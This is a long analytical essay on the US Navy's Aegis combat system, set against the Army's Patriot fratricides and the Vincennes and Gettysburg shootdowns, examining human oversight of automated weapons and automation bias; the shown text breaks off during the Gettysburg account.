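# The Aegis combat system as a model for supervised lethal automation

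## How does Aegis decide to fire, and who controls it?

US Navy cruisers and destroyers use the computerized Aegis combat system to detect and shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. It went to sea in 1983, and a captain can set it to launch missiles without further human orders. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger turned defense analyst, argues that the way the Navy runs Aegis shows how a military can use automated weapons with few accidents. He contrasts it with the Army's Patriot missile units, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but acknowledges that an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988. His argument depends first on what Aegis does automatically and what the crew must do.

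### Why a ship might need automation

The Navy designed Aegis to defend against large raids of Soviet anti-ship cruise missiles arriving almost together around an aircraft carrier. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then in charge of the missile-defense side of Aegis, described these origins in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a public interview from about 2021 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By the time the Navy designed Aegis, some automation was unavoidable. Young (1992) explains in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* that once radar began to direct anti-aircraft weapons, people could no longer run the whole process from detection to engagement by hand, because only computers could do the calculations that coordinate the radar with the missiles.

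The separate case for letting a computer also make the final decision rests on time and numbers. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, opens with a fictional story about a destroyer in the South China Sea. Its captain has set Aegis to wait for an operator's permission before firing, the crew gets less than five seconds' warning of a supersonic salvo, and the ship is lost. Montgomery uses the story to argue for more trust in automation, but the arithmetic is sound, since a missile at Mach 3 covers about a kilometer every second.

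The number of incoming missiles matters as much as their speed. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training center when Scharre visited, thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. But a watch is only ten or twelve people, and they may already be controlling fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles appear from several directions. "You can miss things coming in," Galluch told Scharre. For the last seconds before impact, the Navy uses a separate, more automated close-in weapon system. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that its automated responses are faster than human reactions.

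A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot fire until they act, such as by pressing a button, and *on the loop* if it fires by itself while they watch and can intervene. In either role, the person may fall into *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Requiring a button press gives little protection if the person pressing it simply believes what is on the screen.

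### From radar echo to missile launch

The process starts with the ship's main radar, which searches the sky, follows objects and guides missiles at the same time. It can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the Navy figure in Military Times' *What Navy destroyers bring to the Red Sea fight* (2024). Each object that the system is following, or appears to be following, is called a *track*. The system then merges data from several sensors into a single track file, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains its ships.

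A ship's radar can show threats that aren't there. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz (2025, *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*) that the radar sometimes shows long lines that look like something racing toward the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Sand in the air and atmospheric conditions can produce this clutter. The officer warned that crews remove it from the screen so often that they could end up removing a real missile.

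A computer called Command and Decision then compares each track with the ship's *doctrine*. In most military writing that word means general principles. Here it means a set of if-then rules, approved by the captain, that tell the computer how to treat each kind of threat. Montgomery lists what the rules can refer to:

- where the track is, by range, bearing and altitude
- how it moves, including its course, its speed and how close it will pass
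- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water
- what identity the system has given it
- how it answers *identification friend or foe* (IFF), the radio equipment that queries an aircraft and reads its coded reply

When a track fits a rule, the response depends on which of four settings is in use. In the manual setting, a person selects the track, the team calculates how to bring the missile to its target (the firing solution), and someone presses the button. In Semi-Auto, the computer does part of that calculation, but a person still decides whether to shoot. In Auto SM, the computer carries out more of the sequence, but a person must still take a positive action before anything launches. Auto-Special removes that requirement. Once the captain has activated it and the launchers are live, the system fires at any track that meets its parameters unless someone stops it.

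This is Scharre's account, and a Navy source, Druggan, matches it on three of the four settings. Druggan listed manual, semi-auto, auto and auto-special, and agreed that auto-special runs fully automatically and only in certain situations. But Druggan said that in plain "auto" the system processes everything up to pushing the button "and in some cases can push the button", and that the crew can choose whether to keep a person in the loop at the end. Scharre says that Auto SM always waits for a human, so that claim is less certain than the rest of the account. The two sources may be describing different options within a single setting, or different software versions, but neither gives enough detail to tell.

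A ship can also use several settings at once. Each doctrine statement has its own, so a captain can treat aircraft one way and cruise missiles another, and can switch statements on singly or in groups. Druggan also mentioned doctrine for identifying and displaying tracks, which crews use daily. A ship with every weapon on manual may therefore still rely on automated rules to identify tracks for its sailors.

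### Who writes the rules and who switches them on

Work on a ship's doctrine begins months before the ship deploys. A review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the likely missions, the intelligence and the region, then recommends doctrine statements for the captain to approve. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian missiles differ from Chinese ones.

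The board sorts the statements into two broad groups. *Non-saturation* doctrine is for times when the crew can examine each possible threat carefully. *Saturation* doctrine, which includes Auto-Special, is for an attack with too many weapons for the operators to keep up with. Galluch described grouping the saturation statements so that a single button would activate all of them, after the crew had tested how they overlapped. The overlap needs testing because a statement that looks sensible alone may apply to a track that its drafters meant another statement to cover.

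When the ship arrives in theater, the crew first tests the doctrine against the local traffic to find out whether anything there would cause the system to fire in peacetime. The *Fire Inhibit Switch* (FIS), a keyed hardware switch, makes this test safe. When the key is inserted, a red light shows and no voltage can reach the missiles. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the missiles live. With the key at red or removed, the crew can activate a doctrine statement and watch what the computer tries to shoot.

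Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that power in advance to the tactical action officer, who leads the watch in the ship's combat information center, but only in writing as part of official orders. Galluch had eighteen years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships before becoming captain of one. Druggan said the arrangement exists for accountability, because the commanding officer answers for any weapon that leaves the ship and nobody can blame an algorithm for a mishap. Activation is rare. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, provided it was tested and ready, because a prepared crew can activate it in seconds.

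US policy gives the captain considerable discretion. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Montgomery complains that "appropriate" has no clear definition. On an Aegis ship, the captain in effect defines it by choosing the system's settings.

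How much control the key adds is debatable. Montgomery argues that the Navy has deliberately required a human step before firing, partly through doctrine and partly through the switch, which makes Aegis an in-the-loop weapon in practice. That seems right for a single shot, since someone has to turn the key. But the key controls the launchers, not individual targets. If it stays at green while Auto-Special is active, a single turn authorizes a shot at every later track that fits the rule, and the crew is on the loop for all of them.

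### One aircraft and one missile

In this example, a ship's captain has activated two doctrine statements, and the key is at green. The distances are invented because the Navy does not publish its doctrine, but the mix of settings is an example from Scharre. Auto SM applies to any inbound track within 40 miles that the system has identified as an unknown or hostile aircraft. Auto-Special applies to any inbound track within 20 miles that the system has identified as a cruise missile.

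The first track is at 10,000 feet, moving at 340 knots toward the carrier the ship is guarding. It fits the aircraft rule, so the computer prepares an engagement and waits. An officer selects the track and has it interrogated again. The former destroyer commander who spoke to Ziezulewicz said that a track like this would first suggest a friendly F-18, and that other systems on the ship would soon confirm it. Here they do confirm it, so nobody presses the button.

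The second track is flying just above the waves at 600 knots, or ten nautical miles a minute. It fits the missile rule when it comes within 20 miles, about two minutes from the ship, and the computer fires within seconds. The captain approved the category when activating the statement, but no one has approved this particular shot, and the crew can now only break off the engagement.

Now suppose that the jet passes close to the missile and the two tracks get swapped, as the same commander said can happen with jets and drones, and that the jet's IFF reply does not register. Auto-Special fires at the jet, which now carries the missile's label, and the jet survives only if someone notices the error and acts before the interceptor arrives. The missile carries the jet's label and falls under Auto SM, so Aegis does not fire at it until someone presses a button, and that person may have just decided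 that the track is friendly.

Auto SM for both would have given the crew only a chance to save the jet, because the operator at the button would have been looking at the same wrong label. The choice of setting comes after identification, so it cannot correct a mistaken one. In December 2024 the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on a Navy jet that the ship had identified as a cruise missile, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts.

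### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Scharre saw the settings at work in a simulator at Galluch's training center in Dahlgren, Virginia. Galluch played the captain, and qualified sailors sat at the same terminals they would use at sea. The Navy let Scharre describe what happened but not record the exact commands.

The crew began in manual mode. A simulated track appeared on the screen, and three sailors reported each step as they worked up the firing solution. The tactical action officer turned the key to green on Galluch's order, and a sailor pressed the button. The sequence took well under a minute by Scharre's watch. Semi-Auto cut that by more than half. Scharre gives no time for Auto SM. In Auto-Special, the doctrine was active but the key was still at red, so nothing could launch when the track appeared. Galluch ordered the key to green, and Scharre counted only a few heartbeats before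 a sailor announced that the missiles were away.

The officer turned the key back to red after each shot. Scharre had expected the crew to sit back once the automation took over, and admits he first felt "cheated". In the last run, the crew let Auto-Special fire and then aborted the missile, which disappeared from the radar a few seconds later.

All of this was a staged simulation reported by one visitor. The crew faced one track at a time, knew each was coming and knew what it was. Scharre's timings are good enough to show that each step up in automation saves time, and the run with the abort shows that a crew can still abort a missile in flight if it has a few seconds to spare. The habit of turning the key back after every shot is harder to carry over to a real battle. Auto-Special exists for raids in which missiles arrive faster than people can deal with them, and turning the key back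 between shots would slow the defense when it needs speed.

Scharre concluded that the sailors did not trust the automation, and counted this in their favor. Montgomery also found distrust in interviews with Aegis operators, but concluded that much of it arose because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact and knew that the radar can miss real objects and report ones that are not there. Neither problem could have come up at Dahlgren, where only one statement was active and the screen showed a single clean track.

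## Why does Scharre think Aegis was run more safely than Patriot?

Scharre praised the distrust at Dahlgren, but Army investigators found the opposite among the crews of Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a trailer from which a few soldiers run them. In manual mode, a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at any target that fits its rules unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, one in each mode.

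### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado attack jet was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, but they were allowed to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defense. Scharre writes that the lieutenant in charge, who was twenty-two and fresh out of training, radioed other Patriot units. None of them had the missile on radar, but their radars may have been in the wrong place to detect it. She decided to fire, and both airmen died.

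The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what led to that decision. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for where the Patriots were.

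Scharre is less critical of the crew than the ministry is. He says they had seconds to decide. The ministry says they had about a minute, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Scharre also says a working IFF on the jet would not have helped, since nobody had loaded the codes into the Patriot. But the missing codes were for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, and a Mode 4 reply from the jet would have prevented the shot.

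The wrong classification, the IFF failure and the crew's acceptance of the label were not independent failures, although Scharre (2016) describes them that way in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Patriot classified a track as a hostile missile partly because it gave no IFF reply, so the failed transponder contributed to the wrong label, which then helped persuade the crew. Because one fault could weaken all three safeguards, they gave much less protection than they seemed to.

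### The Hornet

The next day an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar and knocked it out, without hurting anyone. The Army then ordered batteries to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles. They could stay in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to react, but they now kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the service's later study of the shootdowns.

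On 2 April the radar system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The batteries supporting the advance on Baghdad were lined up along the highway rather than spread out, and Scharre thinks that two of their radars probably interfered with each other. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told the command center about the missile. The two reports must have looked like confirmation, but if the radars were interfering with each other, that may have caused both.

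The tactical director at battalion headquarters meant only to prepare for a shot when he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so two interceptors launched as soon as a launcher was ready. This type of interceptor uses its own seeker as it nears the target. The seekers most likely found no missile and locked on to the nearest object, a Navy F/A-18 Hornet flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. White was transmitting IFF, and his jet appeared on the Patriot's radar as an aircraft. Both interceptors hit the jet and killed him.

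The director had taken a positive action before the weapon fired, which by the usual definition puts a human in the loop, but he didn't know that his action would allow it to fire.

Scharre writes that investigators found no one at fault in either case. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story, also reports no finding of negligence in the Tornado case. The Hornet case is less clear, because Hawley says an Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptors after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished either.

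### Two accident rates

Patriot did well against its intended targets. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successful engagements and one probable success, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims success against all nine.

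In *Army of None*, Scharre adds three friendly-fire incidents to these nine engagements and gets three out of twelve, or 25 percent. Hawley leaves out the F-16 incident and gets two out of eleven, or 18 percent. The F-16 incident was friendly fire, but Patriot didn't fire in it, so two out of eleven better measures how often Patriot fired at the wrong target. Scharre himself used that figure in 2016. He says in the book that Army investigators called the 25 percent rate "unacceptable", but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory applied that word to the 18 percent rate in 2007.

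Patriot rarely shot down friendly aircraft relative to the number that flew, even though either figure makes it sound very unreliable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, so Patriot shot down roughly one for every 20,500. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by that much, even very rare mistakes make up a large share of the shots. With only nine real missiles, Patriot would have had to shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in every 450,000 sorties to keep that share below 1 percent. Two accidents are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, but they show that a system can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be dangerous to fly near.

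### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Scharre explains the shootdowns through the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial disasters. Perrow called a failure a *normal accident* when it comes from a system too complex for anyone to foresee how its parts will interact, and so *tightly coupled* that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. His best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off the cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light showing it was closed. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took thirteen seconds, but the operators needed more than two hours to discover the stuck valve.

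Each of those faults was minor, as were most of the faults behind the Tornado shootdown. Scharre also points out that the two Patriot shootdowns had different causes, which suggests that fixing one fault leaves others in place. He even calls the shootdowns inevitable. Yet he also says the Army could have prevented the first one, because tests had shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and nobody had corrected the problem or taught crews about it. Both statements can be true if some accident was inevitable sooner or later, but this particular one was not. But then the theory is little help in predicting how *often* accidents will happen, which is what Scharre wants to compare between the Army and the Navy.

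A rival school of researchers studies *high-reliability organizations*, which run hazardous, complex systems with very few accidents. Their people are highly trained, stay wary, and learn from near misses. Scharre's main example is SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, which began after the USS Thresher sank in 1963. Inspectors check every safety-critical part when a yard installs it and again at each later repair, and the submarine can't return to operations until someone has corrected or formally approved any discrepancy. The Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, but it has never lost one with SUBSAFE certification.

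The book overstates this record. It says that the Navy has operated for over half a century "without losing a single submarine", but the USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The book quotes a rear admiral's testimony to Congress, with an ellipsis where the admiral mentioned the Scorpion. Scharre had quoted the passage in full in 2016, including the explanation that the Scorpion was not certified and that the program would probably not have saved it. One loss in the forty years before the testimony is still a huge improvement on sixteen in forty-eight. It is unclear how far that success carries over to missiles, because SUBSAFE inspectors compare a part with a written specification, and nobody has a specification for what an unknown radar track is. Scharre says lessons from SUBSAFE have shaped how the Navy runs Aegis, but doesn't say which ones.

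### The argument for Aegis

Scharre's case is spread over two chapters. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. An organization that trains its people well, stays wary and learns from near misses will have fewer accidents with a complex weapon than one that doesn't.
2. The officers of an Aegis ship write its firing rules for the mission ahead. Patriot's designers wrote its rules years in advance.
3. Only the captain or the captain's delegate may activate Aegis weapons doctrine, whereas on Patriot a junior officer could make the decision to fire.
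4. The Aegis decision-maker has long experience, whereas the lieutenant in the Tornado case was new.
5. Aegis crews use their system at sea every day. Patriot crews in peacetime mostly watch quiet screens and train on easy scenarios.
6. Navy leaders dread another Vincennes. The Army's Patriot community had a culture of trusting the system without question.
7. Aegis ships went nearly thirty years after the Vincennes without a similar accident, while Patriot had two in less than two weeks.

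So the Navy ran Aegis more safely than the Army ran Patriot, and the reason lies in its people and procedures.

The point about who writes the rules has the best support. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be no airliners or returning jets. The British inquiry similarly thought that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. An Aegis doctrine board exists to make that kind of adjustment. Such a board would have done less for the Hornet, because any sensible rules would have covered a ballistic missile heading for the troops.

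The role of experience is harder to judge. Scharre compares a ship's captain with a lieutenant in a trailer, but the order that led to the Hornet's destruction came from battalion headquarters, one level up. And the captain of the Vincennes gave the order to fire on the airliner himself, so reserving the decision for a captain does not guarantee safety.

Daily use also prepares crews less than it seems to. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews get "consistent objective feedback" from their surroundings, which is surely true when they find and identify tracks. But captains rarely activate weapons doctrine, so their crews get almost no practice supervising a system that is free to fire.

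The evidence that Navy leaders feared another Vincennes is mostly testimony. Hawley, an Army researcher, told Scharre they were "absolutely paranoid" about it. He is a more reliable source on his own service. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. After Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. A good record made people careless, and a long quiet period could plausibly do the same to a navy.

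The two safety records are also hard to compare, because Patriot's covers about thirty days of war under a crowded sky, while Aegis's covers mostly peacetime patrols. The Defense Science Board gives reasons for the shootdowns that have little to do with culture, among them poor IFF performance and weak links between air-defense systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It also notes that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which never came. The Navy might have done better with Patriot under the same conditions, but nobody has tested this.

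### A key at red and a launcher on standby

In one respect, the Aegis crew at Dahlgren and the Patriot battery that shot down White operated very similarly. Both left the computer free to choose a target, while one human step held back the missiles. The Dahlgren crew kept the FIS at red even with Auto-Special active, and the Patriot battery had automatic mode on but kept its launchers on standby. Neither Scharre nor Hawley makes this comparison, so it is an inference from their descriptions. It fits a table in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) that pairs Auto-Special with Patriot's automatic mode.

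The main remaining difference between the two systems was what the person giving the order knew. Galluch had ordered the doctrine active himself, in the same room and with the same team, before he ordered the key to green. The Patriot tactical director was giving orders to a separate unit, and either did not know that it was in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The wording of the order made this worse, because "ready" sounds like a preparation, whereas green on an Aegis ship means that the missiles are live. The Patriot procedure was also only days old, while Aegis crews train with the key.

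If this is right, the FIS is a reliable safeguard only if the captain knows which doctrine is active. A tactical action officer who took over a watch without learning that Auto-Special was on could turn the key just to get ready and unintentionally fire.

### Two kinds of bias

Kahn and colleagues, writing for a Georgetown University research center, use the same contrast to show how organizations create automation bias. They find a "bias towards the system" in the Army and a "bias towards the human" in the Navy. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Much of the study's evidence on Patriot comes from the same Army research that Scharre used, so it restates his view more than it confirms it.

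They are also less impressed by the Navy's approach than Scharre is. They treat the two biases as different ways to go wrong, with the Vincennes as the Navy's example, and conclude that neither is fail-safe. One of their sources, a 1991 Navy training manual, illustrates this. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy. A crew that followed this advice would have shown a healthy distrust of the equipment and could still have shot down the Tornado.

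### How far Scharre takes the argument

Scharre says the Navy's submarine and Aegis crews have managed complex, hazardous systems safely, "at least during peacetime", but he doubts that many others could do the same. He does not claim that Aegis proves autonomous weapons safe. The training is expensive. Hawley told him that the Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready, which gives commanders a reason not to make the training too hard. Hawley called the Army "too sloppy an organization" for the rigor these systems need. In 2016 Scharre thought it "effectively impossible" to apply SUBSAFE's standards to all autonomous weapons across many militaries and countries.

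War undermines the method because crews become reliable by meeting the same conditions again and again, and few see combat often enough to learn from it. An enemy will also look for a flaw in the rules and keep using it until a person notices, because the system can't adapt by itself.

Scharre's last objection applies only to fully autonomous weapons, which nobody can supervise or stop while they operate. High reliability comes from people who notice that something is wrong and change what they are doing, and a fully autonomous weapon would have no such people present. Even the Patriot crews, who failed to prevent the first mistake, were there to prevent a string of them. Scharre thinks the interference behind the Hornet's loss was rare enough that it probably would not have happened twice. But a Patriot with nobody to halt it might have kept shooting down jets that came in to land with dead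 transponders. He adds that a low tested error rate can mislead, because a weapon with a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting a friend will hit hundreds of them if it meets friendly forces millions of times in a campaign.

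## What do mistaken shootdowns by Aegis ships show?

Scharre relies on people to notice when an automated weapon is about to make a mistake. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, even though more than a dozen people were on watch in its combat information center and its computer had the right data. The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

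### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran and Iraq were at war and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where US warships were escorting tankers. In May 1987 Iraq had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and after that US captains no longer had to wait for someone to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport its air force shared with airlines.

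That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. At 06:43 GMT the cruiser and a frigate opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away, heading toward the ship, and an operator labeled it an unknown aircraft, assumed to be an enemy. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, which listed the flight for 06:20.

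The airliner's IFF equipment was sending a civilian code, but at about 06:50 the supervisor saw a military reply that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had probably selected the airliner as it left the airport, and that the IFF console then stayed set to receive replies from that area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis never attached the military reply to the airliner's track, but a crew member tagged the track as an F-14 on the large display.

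Then one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. Captain Will Rogers told the admiral commanding the task force that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The admiral agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

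The Vincennes broadcast its warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, and nobody on Flight 655 answered. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. A pilot who heard a warning might not have known it was meant for him, because the Vincennes addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course, speed and altitude, not its transponder code.

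The crew was in the loop throughout. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. At about 15 miles a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, and less than half a minute later Rogers decided to fire. He turned the firing key, a sailor pressed the button, and two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, killing all 290 people on board.

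| | What Aegis recorded at launch | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Civilian code only | Military code linked to F-14s, and a wrong civilian code |

The figure of 7,800 feet was real, but it was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The crew's version also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first described a fast, diving aircraft outside its air corridor, when the airliner was actually climbing inside it.

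Scharre writes that an Iranian F-14 took off at about the same time as the airliner. Fogarty's public report does not support this. The only F-14 it shows taking off at 06:47 was American, from the carrier USS Forrestal. One other Iranian aircraft, whose type the censors blacked out, left Bandar Abbas about seven minutes after the airliner, as the Vincennes was firing. An F-14 may still have been involved. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* names one as the most likely source of the military reply, and one parked at the airport would fit Fogarty's explanation. In that case, the crew had one aircraft and a stray signal, rather than two aircraft in the air to choose between.

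### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

Scharre treats the shootdown as human error and thinks more automation might have prevented it. Fogarty came close to this view, concluding that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only its data. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) go further in *What is Human in Judgment*. They write, in introducing an experiment with army cadets, that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. They call this a case of algorithm aversion, the unjustified distrust of a machine's advice.

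Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude and read its civilian code, but it did not classify it as an airliner. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The civilian code proved little by itself, because military aircraft can send one too.

The crew also did not compare the computer's altitude with their own and prefer theirs. The senior air-warfare officer, sitting next to Rogers, passed on the reports of a dive without looking at the readout in front of him. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt the people he worked with. The initial misidentification happened because the supervisor believed an electronic reading, which looks more like automation bias than aversion.

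Whether more automation would have helped depends on which tasks the Navy automated. An alert that the aircraft was climbing might have made Rogers hesitate. Auto-Special, with a rule for hostile aircraft, would have relied on the identity the crew had entered, and could have fired when the aircraft was 20 miles away, a distance at which Rogers chose to wait.

Even a correct altitude report might not have saved the flight. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and the ship would have treated any unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft much as it treated an F-14. Rogers's behavior fits Crist's view better, since he held fire for lack of evidence and then decided within seconds of hearing about the dive,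 although he was also running out of time.

### Explanations from the displays

The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time. They had to read it from a smaller display, which gave a number but did not show whether the plane was climbing or descending. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have read out the range, which really was decreasing, and others might have mistaken it for altitude.

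Another explanation involves the track's number. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, but Aegis then adopted the number 4131, which the Sides was using. In Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction of what may have followed, which Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing*, Aegis gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A sailor who asked about 4474 would then have heard about an aircraft that really was descending.

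Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out Dotterway's version. Fogarty's own timeline shows that at 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the ship reported for the airliner. The match is suggestive, but that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so it does not explain the 7,800-foot figure, and the operator was not the petty officer who reported the dive.

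After the shootdown, the task force in the Gulf revised its radio warnings. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the IFF console follow a selected track, and live missile exercises in which some drones fly like airliners. The secretary of defense approved most of his recommendations and sent them to the Navy for action.

### Accidents that begin in procurement

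Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks the important mistakes came more than a decade earlier. Perrow's theory and the research on high-reliability organizations both focus on what happens once a military is using a system, while Ding looks at how it buys the software. Defense contractors have usually followed the waterfall model, a fixed sequence in which they agree on the requirements, design the system, write the code, test it and deliver it. Future users get a serious say only near the end.

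This can cause accidents in three ways. The displays may be hard to use under pressure. Designers may miss dangers that an experienced operator would have seen. And when operators do report a fault, it may be too late or too expensive to fix it.

The Vincennes fits the first of these best. Fogarty's report never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems of this kind, pushed in the mid-1970s for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ended up screaming at his boss about it. He also told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Congressional auditors criticized the testing in a report that came out three weeks after the shootdown but drew on interviews from before it. Crews in the Aegis trials could guess roughly where and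 when the test threats would appear.

For Patriot, Ding gives more weight to known faults, such as poor IFF performance and the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding accepts that the false missile track behind the Hornet's loss fits Perrow's theory better, since designers would have struggled to foresee it.

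Ding is persuasive about why operators misread these systems, but less so about how often accidents happen. Aegis ships ran for decades on software developed through the same process, without another known case like the Vincennes. Three of Ding's four cases are accidents, and he doesn't compare them with a similar set of waterfall systems that stayed safe. His one success is the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers worked closely with its users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. That is a single operation, and the software didn't control weapons.

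But his theory weakens one part of Scharre's case. A doctrine board can adapt the firing rules to a region, but it can't redesign the screen or repair the code.

### The Gettysburg

The next known mistaken shootdown by an Aegis ship came in the early hours of 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

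The strike group had launched its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen the evening before, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. Link 16, the data network that ships and jets use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Commanders then reassigned strike jets to air defense, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. By the time the jets came back, people on his ship believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

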